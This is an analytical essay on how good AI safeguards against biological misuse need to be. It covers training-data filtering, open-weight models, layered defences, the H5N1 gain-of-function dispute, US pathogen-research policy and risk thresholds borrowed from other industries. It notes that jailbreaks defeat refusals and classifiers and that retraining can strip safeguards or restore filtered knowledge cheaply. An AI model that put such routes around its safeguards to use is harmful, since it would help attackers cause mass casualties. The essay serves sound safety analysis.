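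The numbers are invented, and real dangerous requests won't follow a bell curve because attackers choose their wording. But the direction of the effect is right, and Anthropic made the same tradeoff for Fable 5, with a larger cybersecurity safety margin than in any earlier launch. Blocking a whole subject also means that an attacker can no longer pass as a student or a vaccine researcher and has to hide that he is asking about biology at all.

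Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme case, a system that accepts only questions from an approved list and returns only answers that people have checked. It would almost never release dangerous information, provided that the reviewers had also considered what someone could learn by combining the answers. Near-perfection is therefore possible if usefulness doesn't matter, since such a system would be closer to a reference book than to an assistant.

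### Knowledge the model never learned

Filters and refusals are meant to block the output of dangerous material that a model learned in training. If a developer removes that material from the training data, the model may have none to output.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about one document in 12. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

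The researchers measured the models' dangerous knowledge with a set of harmless stand-in questions. They first had to clean the set, because choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46% of the time. On a version where the model rated each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by further training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of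 harmful material.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filter slowed their largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute.

Developers can build a model that lacks knowledge of a subject, but O'Brien's own results and later ones give three reasons why it may not stay that way.

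A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it himself, so the model might add little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where much of a model's value lies in explaining and connecting material that the user doesn't understand.

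Resistance to retraining is also cheap to overcome in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing O'Brien's filtering would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this and expect data to be the real obstacle. The people who made the stand-in questions and accompanying documents reported spending over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect.

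Data is much less of an obstacle for the specialised models that biologists use to study proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models on a public protein database, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. However, much of the loss came from one family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some others. Further training on the removed sequences, which anyone can download, restored the lost ability for $47 to $79, even in the largest model.

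The last difficulty is that none of these studies tested whether a much more capable model could infer the knowledge filtered out of its training data, as the Frontier Model Forum warned it might. O'Brien's models were small and deliberately undertrained. By August 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained what they removed or how well it worked.

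Filtering the training data is still a valuable addition to a closed model. Outsiders can't retrain the model, which is the cheapest way to undo the filtering, unless the company offers that service. A jailbreak that defeats both the refusals and the classifiers would also extract less of the hazardous information.

### Models that anyone can modify

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot fix failed safeguards in copies people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open-weight models with enabling new research and giving more people access to powerful tools, but adds that nobody can recall them after release. Guerra's team at RAND, which found safeguards cheap to remove, also found that the open-weight models it tested were quite comparable in capability to frontier models, and that many capable actors could obtain and modify one. Guerra thinks it is unclear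 whether anyone will ever make safeguards that resist such tampering.

Retraining a model takes skill that not everyone has, which still provides some protection. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, argues that this protection is fading because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering. If so, the remaining barrier is mostly the cost of retraining, which was under $100 in the experiments above.

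Open-weight models limit what even a perfect safeguard on a closed model can achieve. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 3% with an unprotected closed model, and 2.5% with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards. If a perfect safeguard is added to the closed model, he switches to the open one and his chance falls from 3% to 2.5%, which removes a quarter of the uplift from AI. If the best open-weight model gave him only a 1.2% chance, the same safeguard would remove nine-tenths of the uplift.

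The ceiling therefore depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months, based on studies published in 2024. A near-perfect safeguard on a closed model mainly delays misuse of each new level of capability by about that long. The delay could be very valuable if governments and laboratories use it to improve other defences. The ceiling also matters less for novices who would use a familiar chatbot but would never set up their own model.

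Anthropic has proposed scoring cybersecurity jailbreaks partly by uplift, meaning how far they take the user beyond widely available tools, including weaker models. If developers judged biology this way, each new open-weight release would make failures of closed models look less serious, even though the total danger had grown. This scoring makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor measure of public safety.

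Developers of open-weight models have done little to show how risky their models are after tampering. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026 against four kinds of evaluation they recommend for open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

The forum post *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* guesses that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year. It still judges the benefits to be larger, because open models reduce the risk of people losing control of AI later, but considers this too uncertain to campaign for their release. The figure is one person's rough judgement and is about eight times Luca Righetti's central estimate for AI in general. Anyone who accepts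 even a tenth of it should focus less on the last fraction of a percent in a closed model's miss rate and more on defences that work whichever model the attacker used.

### Three layers and one shared cause

Several safeguards combined might be near-perfect even if none is on its own. If three layers each miss 10% of attempts and fail independently, 0.1% of attempts would get past all three.

Now suppose that some shared cause makes all three fail at once, and that it is present 2% of the time. In the other 98% the layers fail independently as before. The combined miss rate is

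0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 2.1%

which is 21 times higher than the independent figure.

| | No shared cause | Shared cause 1% of the time | Shared cause 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer misses 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Each layer misses 1% | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

As with universal jailbreaks, the shared cause of failure soon matters more than the miss rates of the individual layers, so a developer in that position should stop refining its classifiers and look for anything that could disable all the layers at once.

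Several safeguards within one company can fail from a shared cause. A configuration error can switch off a whole chain of checks. A classifier that the company built from its own language model may have the same blind spots as the model it guards. A malicious scientist at a respected institute may use the same credentials to pass a developer's vetting, appear normal in its account monitoring and buy materials without trouble. Adding more layers that rely on those credentials does not solve this problem of hidden intent.

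Layers are more likely to fail independently when different organisations run them and look at different evidence. Screening of DNA orders is an example, since it works the same way whether the customer's plan came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

Order screening is also imperfect. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software did not reliably detect one class of dangerous orders, and the software's makers then fixed it. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, puts detection after the fix at about 97%.

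A safeguard with a 3% miss rate would be poor on its own but could be very useful behind another layer. If a model's safeguards let 1% of attackers get all the help they need, and screening then misses 3% of those, three attackers in 10,000 get past both.

That multiplication probably understates the risk. The 97% detection rate was measured on test sequences, and an attacker can try several suppliers. If five suppliers used unrelated software, each with a 3% miss rate, his chance of getting an order past at least one would be about 14%. Some suppliers may not screen at all. The layers can also affect each other, since RAND (2026) lists help with getting around biosecurity controls among the main dangers of AI in biology. If an attacker who had defeated the model's safeguards could use its advice to raise his chance of passing screening from 3% to 15%, his combined chance of success would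 be 15 in 10,000 instead of three. That would still be much lower than with either layer alone.

### Defences along the whole pathway

RAND's August 2026 strategy (lead author Guerra) extends this idea from the model to the whole course of an attack. It is designed for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Ten times that toll would be 70 million deaths, about 28 times as many as in the epidemic in Righetti's central case. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND considers the danger potentially catastrophic but manageable.

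Guerra groups the strategy's nine measures into four lines of defence:

- managing access to information, through stronger model safeguards and controlled access for legitimate users;
- keeping materials from attackers, for instance by screening orders for DNA and RNA;
- detecting misuse early through real-time monitoring;
- responding fast and tracing an attack to its source, so that fewer people think they could get away with one.

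*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends a similar mix of safeguards: removing dangerous information from models, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, paying outsiders to report weaknesses, enforcing existing rules on materials, and checking records before anyone makes the DNA.

Model safeguards lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, the prospect of being caught lowers the number of attempts, and a fast response lowers the number of deaths from each successful attack. If each of the three fell by half, expected deaths would fall to an eighth. A jailbreak doesn't slow a public health agency's response, so these effects should be more independent than those of two classifiers in the same company. Deterrence may also work on states, which model safeguards hardly affect, though it will do little to stop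 someone who doesn't expect to survive.

Novelty is the shared cause of failure that deserves most attention. RAND worries that AI could help people design biological agents that do not exist in nature. Screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, people have no immunity to a new agent, and doctors would have no treatment ready. A model that could design such an agent might weaken several of RAND's defences at once. Because the other layers offer less protection in that case, the model's own safeguards would have to be much closer to perfect than for help with known agents.

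## How dual-use research decides what risk is acceptable

Biologists were making viruses that do not exist in nature long before anyone worried that AI might design them, and governments have had to decide which of those experiments to allow. The best-known case began in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread more easily between mammals. Natural H5N1 had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the researchers hoped to find genetic signs of adaptation to mammals that public health laboratories could watch for. Work that gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability of this kind is called gain-of-function research.

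### Whether to publish the H5N1 studies

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, who led one of the teams, announced at a conference that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent his to *Nature*. Both journals asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, to review the papers before publication. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded work after scientists had submitted them.

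The board advised the government to ask for versions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that the board's chair said the likely harm from publishing outweighed the benefit, and that the board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. Critics doubted that the details could be shared with those people and kept from everyone else. Flu laboratories in many countries had a legitimate need, and details shared that widely would probably leak. A group small enough to be safe might leave out the laboratories most likely to encounter a dangerous new strain.

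Withholding the methods also came late. In Nick Bostrom's terms, removing them would reduce the data hazard, but Fouchier's announcement had already created the idea hazard, since virologists now knew that the experiment could work. At most, redaction could delay skilled groups and perhaps stop unskilled ones.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings could help surveillance. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to share the details with only some scientists. Both papers appeared that year.

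Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* quotes three leading researchers who wanted to restart because the conditions for safe work "have been met in some countries". By then the argument had moved from whether to publish the results to whether anyone should do the experiments. It is easier to intervene before an experiment, because a funder can decline to pay for making a virus, while an advisory board can do little about a result that a scientist has already described in public.

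### Two estimates of the same risk

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of a laboratory accident by multiplying the chance that a worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection starts a pandemic, and the number of people the pandemic would kill.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2004 to 2010. Four infections had occurred in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The two put the chance that such an infection would spread worldwide at 5% to 60%. For the death toll, they and others who made similar estimates assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's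 seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, or between 17 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplying the low figures gives about 1,700 expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. The high figures give about 1.9 million.

In January 2015, Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that the estimate described average laboratories and ignored the precautions in his own. None of the infections in the US reports involved a virus, so he began with a rate below one in 70,000 per person per year and reduced it step by step.

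| Fouchier's step | Multiply by | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 0.1 | His assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 0.35 | Flu vaccine about 65% effective in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 0.2 | Early treatment about 80% effective |
| *Chance of infection, per person per year* | *1 in 10 million* | |
| Treated and vaccinated people shed less virus | 0.01 | His assumption, with some supporting studies |
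| Quarantine after possible exposure | 0.01 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 0.5 | His assumption |

He applied the last three steps to the 5% to 60% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. With ten people having access to his facility, he expected an infection to spread to someone else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years", and noted that the Earth is only about five billion years old.

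Converted to the same units, the two calculations compare as follows.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Spread, given an infection | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Both | 0.01% to 0.12% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

The chance of spread makes the biggest difference, almost all of it from two factors of 100, one for reduced shedding and one for quarantine. The death toll matters much less, since even with a toll of 1.6 billion, Fouchier's probabilities give only about 0.05 expected deaths a year. He also thought the assumed tolls were unrealistic, partly because ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it.

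### Which estimate to believe

Fouchier's low risk estimates depend on the assumption that precautions fail independently, which also makes layers of AI safeguards look stronger than they are. But a worker who does not know she was exposed will neither take antiviral drugs nor go into quarantine, so both precautions fail together. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites a study that put the chance of a laboratory escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. If 10% of exposures go unnoticed, treatment and quarantine together multiply the risk by about 0.1, rather than the 0.002 that Fouchier's figures imply, so the risk would be about 50 times higher than he estimated.

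That is still far below the estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, but the reasoning behind such a small figure could be wrong. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's precautions work no better than those of an average laboratory. Based on the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby, the yearly chance of a pandemic would then be at least one in ten million, more than 3,000 times his highest figure. Nobody could be confident enough in six judgements multiplied together to support a claim about 33 billion years.

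Fouchier's starting point is also weaker than it looks. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) point out that, by the rule of three, 2,044 laboratory-years without an infection are still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% they began with. The upper limit should be higher still because many of those laboratories did not work at biosafety level 3, as Fouchier acknowledged. If only 500 of the laboratory-years were relevant, the rate could be as high as 0.6%. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories usually under-report infections.

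Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, also makes a fair complaint about Lynn Klotz, another critic of his figures. He points out that Klotz had not shown how to adjust the numbers for the precautions in place, which he calls "the key challenge in this debate". Applying the average infection rate to a laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff in effect assumes that those precautions do nothing, which can't be right either. The 5% to 60% estimate for spread has better support, at least for a virus that reaches an untreated community. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, mentions two other models that found 5% to 15% and 1% to 30%.

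The true figure for Fouchier's laboratory was probably well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and far above his own, but the range of possible values is too wide to be of much use. Policy, though, has to account for all the laboratories doing the work, not just the safest. If ten laboratories each had a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, the chance of at least one infection over ten years would be 18%, and a few careless laboratories could account for most of that risk. Once a method is public, less careful laboratories can use it as well. Klotz wanted an indefinite pause until all such work was done in a few specially built laboratories, unless researchers could redesign it to avoid making a live virus of this kind. Fouchier likewise wanted the research to restart only in laboratories with precautions comparable to his.

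### What a commissioned study could measure

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS and commissioned an independent analysis of the risks and benefits. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific finished the analysis, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, in 2016. Gryphon mainly quantified the risks of accidents, and mostly estimated relative risk, which is how much worse the escape of a virus altered in a particular way would be than the escape of the natural strain. This comparison avoids part of the dispute between Fouchier and his critics, because the unknown accident rate is about the same for both strains and cancels out.

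Deliberate misuse was much harder to quantify. Gryphon could model the possible consequences of somebody stealing a virus or infecting a worker on purpose, but it had no reliable estimate of how often people try. Laboratory-years and accidents are at least partly recorded, while there is no comparable record of people who considered stealing a pathogen and decided against it. The study assessed the danger from published information only qualitatively, and did the same for the benefits.

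So the study could help rank experiments by the harm an accident would do, but it could not produce the total needed to compare risk with benefit. This is discouraging for AI safeguards because a model's answers mainly raise the risks of misuse and the spread of information, the two kinds that Gryphon could not count.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Even if the numbers were known, people would disagree about how to use them. On an expected-value view, an experiment is acceptable if, on average, it prevents more deaths than it causes. Fouchier leaned towards this view when he argued that nature is far more likely than a laboratory to produce the next pandemic. Influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3.3% a year. But a large natural risk supports the research only to the extent that the research reduces it. If a laboratory pandemic would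 be as deadly as a natural one, then at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates a laboratory's findings would have to reduce deaths from natural pandemics by 0.3% to 3.6% to prevent as many deaths as the laboratory causes. At Fouchier's rates, almost any benefit would be enough.

One laboratory's work could conceivably produce a 1% cut, but this would be hard to demonstrate. The expected-value view therefore yields a clear answer only once someone has chosen between the two estimates.

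Precaution offers a way to decide without choosing. If a mistake could kill millions, one may demand that the people who want to run the experiment show that it is safe, and refuse until they do. Lipsitch and his co-authors, among them the ethicist Nicholas Evans, take roughly this position. As Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, sets it out, their argument is:

1. Other research or public health work would answer the important questions, or protect people, at least as well.
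2. Making potential pandemic pathogens puts large numbers of people at great risk.
3. So the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and the work is unjustified unless an objective quantitative analysis proves otherwise.

After the 2015 dispute and the Gryphon study, the exception at the end looks almost impossible to meet. The usual objection to precaution also applies, which is that refusing has its own worst case. If the experiments did give early warning of a natural pandemic, banning them could also lead to millions of deaths.

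Much therefore depends on the first premise, which comes from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments drawn up after the trials of Nazi doctors, and from the Belmont Report, its later American counterpart. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani read the code as allowing an experiment that endangers life only if the benefit is large enough and can't be obtained by safer means. Lipsitch and Evans admit that these documents protect people who take part in research, but think the reasons behind them apply to bystanders too.

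The test for safer means is stricter than a plain comparison of risk and benefit. Suppose a risky project is expected to save 100 lives and cause 30 deaths, while a safer one is expected to save 90 and cause one. The risky project passes an ordinary risk-benefit test, with a net gain of 70 lives, but compared with the safer one, it saves ten more lives and causes 29 more deaths. Lipsitch and his co-authors call this judging a study by its marginal benefit. Whether the H5N1 work fails this test depends on whether safer experiments could have found the same genetic signs, and flu researchers disagreed about that. Marginal benefit is still probably the most useful idea in the dispute, because people can often compare two projects even when they can't quantify either one.

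Fouchier also objected that most of the safety arguments "apply equally to natural pathogens", which laboratories handle every day. He is right about the accidents, but their consequences differ. A flu strain that escapes from a laboratory when it is already circulating adds little to the existing spread, whereas an altered virus could start a pandemic that would not otherwise have happened.

Who may take the decision is a separate question. A virologist accepts the danger of her own work, but the people who would die in a pandemic have mostly never heard of it, and many live in countries that would be the last to get a vaccine. Individual consent from everyone on Earth is impossible, and strictly requiring it would also rule out ordinary hospital work with infectious patients. The practical substitute is consent through institutions, with open rules and accountable officials. Michael Selgelid,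 a bioethicist whose analysis the US government had commissioned, proposed a test that covers justice, democratic governance, international engagement, proportionality (whether the benefits are large enough for the risks) and minimising risk. He treated these as matters of degree, so a study becomes more acceptable the better it does on each.

If institutions consent on the public's behalf, the public has to be able to see what the institutions agreed to. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the US government to publish each review before the work began, have senior officials sign every approval, and seek a common international approach.

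### The American rules since 2017

The US Department of Health and Human Services ended the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a framework for reviewing experiments one at a time. Officials weighed the risks and benefits of each proposed experiment that would make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent before deciding whether to fund it.

In May 2024 the White House announced new rules for risky pathogen research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review than before, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but complained that the government would still not tell the public in detail which risky research it had assessed.

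A year later, in May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a stricter policy. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without one. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It replaces the 2017 and 2024 rules, as well as older ones from 2012 and 2014.

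The new policy bans federal funding for any experiment with a biological agent that aims to produce one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, weakening vaccine protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Under the earlier rules, officials could approve such work after review. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, called the ban the first "explicit prohibition".

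A single independent body reviews experiments that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes, and has 90 days to advise the funder. Scientists have to state in writing whether their work falls under the policy. The body may check up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not covered. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

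The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Using software to design a new agent is therefore allowed, but the policy applies once a proposal includes making it. The White House says it will set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Privately funded research is mostly outside the policy, and the government says banning it would take new legislation.

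In autumn 2026, the suspension that followed the executive order is still the rule that restricts research in practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as possibly dangerous on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to do this, until 17 November, although another passage allows 180. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects are on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

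### An export licence in the Netherlands

The Dutch government instead applied export controls to Fouchier's paper. In 2012 it told him that sending the manuscript to *Science* counted as exporting sensitive technology and required a licence. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed it, but an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015. His laboratory also had to satisfy Dutch inspectors and, because of its American connections, US inspectors every three years.

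American officials control dual-use research mainly through funding, so a scientist with a private backer can avoid much of the control. Export licensing applies to everyone, however their research is funded, but only when the information is about to leave the country, by which time the virus already exists. It also gives trade officials a decision that needs a virologist's knowledge. In both systems, officials judge each case separately, without a stated level of risk that would be too high.

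### Categories instead of a number

Regulators in some other hazardous industries do set numerical limits. Every version of the American rules has used words.

| Year | How the rules describe the risk |
|---|---|
| 2017 | A pathogen that is "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" |
| 2024 | An experiment after which a pathogen "may pose a significant threat to public health" |
| 2026 | A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome that could have "significant negative societal consequences" |

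The quarrel over H5N1 shows why a numerical risk limit would have been hard to use. If the limit were one pandemic per million laboratory-years, Fouchier's experiments would exceed it at least a hundredfold on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, but fall below it by a factor of more than 30,000 on his own. The dispute would then have been over whose calculation to use, and the applicant, who knows the laboratory best, has the most to gain from a low estimate. A limit on accidents would also leave out deliberate misuse, which the Gryphon study could not quantify. And researchers may not know how dangerous an altered virus is until they have made it.

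Lists of named pathogens were the older alternative to a numerical risk limit. They are easy to follow, but they miss whatever nobody thought to include. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues say in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that lists can also create a false sense of security. They prefer rules based on what an experiment could do, whichever organism it starts from, and recommend the same approach for testing AI models, starting with pandemic risks. The 2026 policy makes a similar shift. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed gain-of-function work, welcomes the policy's individual review of doubtful cases because no set of lists could cover everything that will emerge in biology.

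The drawback is that nobody can be sure beforehand what the words mean. Under the 2026 policy, work "has the potential" for a listed outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is "highly unlikely". One expert might draw that line at 5% and another at 0.1%. Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, said the policy's effects could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology objects in ASM (2026) that the categories are broad enough to impede work on infectious disease and outbreak preparation. A scientist who risks five years without funding will probably avoid work that might be near the line, and the paused tuberculosis projects suggest that officials are cautious too.

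The definition also covers how likely an experiment is to produce a dangerous property, but barely addresses how likely the resulting pathogen is to escape. Good containment therefore counts for less than it did. If Fouchier proposed his 2011 experiment today, he could not justify it by showing that his cabinets were airtight. This approach is defensible, given how little anyone could verify about his six factors, but it treats the best and worst laboratories alike.

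Even with perfectly worded rules, case-by-case review doesn't require anyone to add up the risks across projects, because each panel judges only one. If reviewers approved 100 projects, each with a one-in-10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, every decision might look reasonable. Together, the projects would have about a 1% chance per year of starting one, which is nearly a third of the natural rate of influenza pandemics.

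## What failure rate an AI safeguard may have

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations state how much total risk is too much, often as a number, while reviewers who approve experiments one at a time never have to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews such limits in several industries to assess whether AI companies and their regulators could use them too.

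### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year should see such a failure from any one cause about once a century. According to European aviation guidance, regulators based this limit on past accidents. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided the resulting rate of one in ten million equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

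In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In between, the operator has to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve would prevent 0.1 expected deaths and the regulator values a life at $10 million, so the benefit is worth $1 million. The operator would have to fit the valve if it cost $2 million, but probably not if it cost $100 million. Critics say ALARP is vague and can make people too cautious.

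The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its 1986 safety goals relative to dangers people already face. Living near a nuclear plant should raise a person's risk of dying in an accident and their risk of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1% each. The commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants need new general safety requirements.

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare disasters. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk every year, about one of them might die each year, or all of them might die together once in a million years. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill a lot of people. These vary far more than the limits for individuals, where one in a million a year is common across industries. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable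 yearly chance runs from one in a million, for moving dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. That is a 100,000-fold range, so other industries don't offer a single standard to copy.

### Failures that somebody is trying to cause

These limits work best when failure rates are fairly stable. If a type of valve failed once in 10,000 uses last year, it will probably fail about as often next year. But a classifier that failed once in 100,000 attempts last year may fail every time after someone finds a universal jailbreak, so even an accurate past rate may not predict the future one.

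For the same reason, the aviation calculation would not work for AI safeguards. It started from a record of past accidents and divided the risk among separate faults. There is no such record for biological attacks that used AI, and an attacker will look for the weakest point or one trick that causes several faults at once.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Instead, it describes an attacker's strength, equipment and inside help, and requires plants to be able to defeat that attacker. Joshua Clymer's safety case for AI safeguards is similar in that it covers novices with less than $30,000. This kind of standard doesn't require predicting how often attackers will try. But someone still has to choose which attacker to plan for, and a safeguard that meets the standard may do nothing against a stronger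 one.

Limits on harm carry over to AI safeguards better than limits on failure do. A government can decide how many expected deaths a year it will accept from a technology, whether they come from accidents or attacks. It then needs a way to turn that number into a requirement for the safeguard.

### From deaths a year to a share of attackers

Let R be the expected deaths a year that a model would add if it had no safeguards, and T the most that a government or developer will accept. If safeguards fail for a share f of attackers, who then get all the model's help, while the others get none, the model adds f × R deaths a year. To stay within the threshold,

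f ≤ T/R

Luca Righetti's central estimate for future AI gives an R of 12,000 deaths a year.

| Threshold T (expected deaths a year) | Share of attackers for whom safeguards may fail |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 8% |

Borrowing T from another industry gives an even wider range. If each person's yearly risk of death may rise by at most one in a million, the limit allows about 8,000 extra deaths a year among the world's eight billion people, so safeguards could fail against two-thirds of attackers. This is absurdly lax because an epidemic spreads a small risk over everyone alive.

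The limits for accidents with many deaths imply a very different failure rate. In Righetti's estimate, AI raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points. Keeping that increase below the UK limit of one in a million would mean safeguards could fail for only one attacker in 8,500. The Swiss limit would allow one in 850 million. Both limits are for accidents with 1,000 deaths, so a regulator who applied the same principle to millions of deaths would probably set a stricter limit.

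The formula treats all attackers as equally dangerous, which favors the developer. People who get past a safeguard are likely to be more capable than average, and may also be better at the rest of the work. If safeguards fail for 0.08% of attackers but those attackers are ten times as dangerous as the average, the model adds about 100 deaths a year instead of ten. Partial help can cause the opposite error, because the formula counts an attacker who gets half the answers as either a full safeguard failure or no failure. Clymer's method, which measures delay, handles partial help better but needs many more estimates.

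The required failure rate also falls as models improve. If a new model doubles R, the safeguards have to fail half as often to keep the risk the same. A developer that reports the same failure rate for each model generation is therefore letting the risk grow.

### The same limit per query

Developers mostly test individual requests, so they also need to know what a limit per attacker means for each request. Suppose the limit is 0.1% of attackers, and an attacker needs 20 answers and tries each question up to 50 times, as in the earlier examples.

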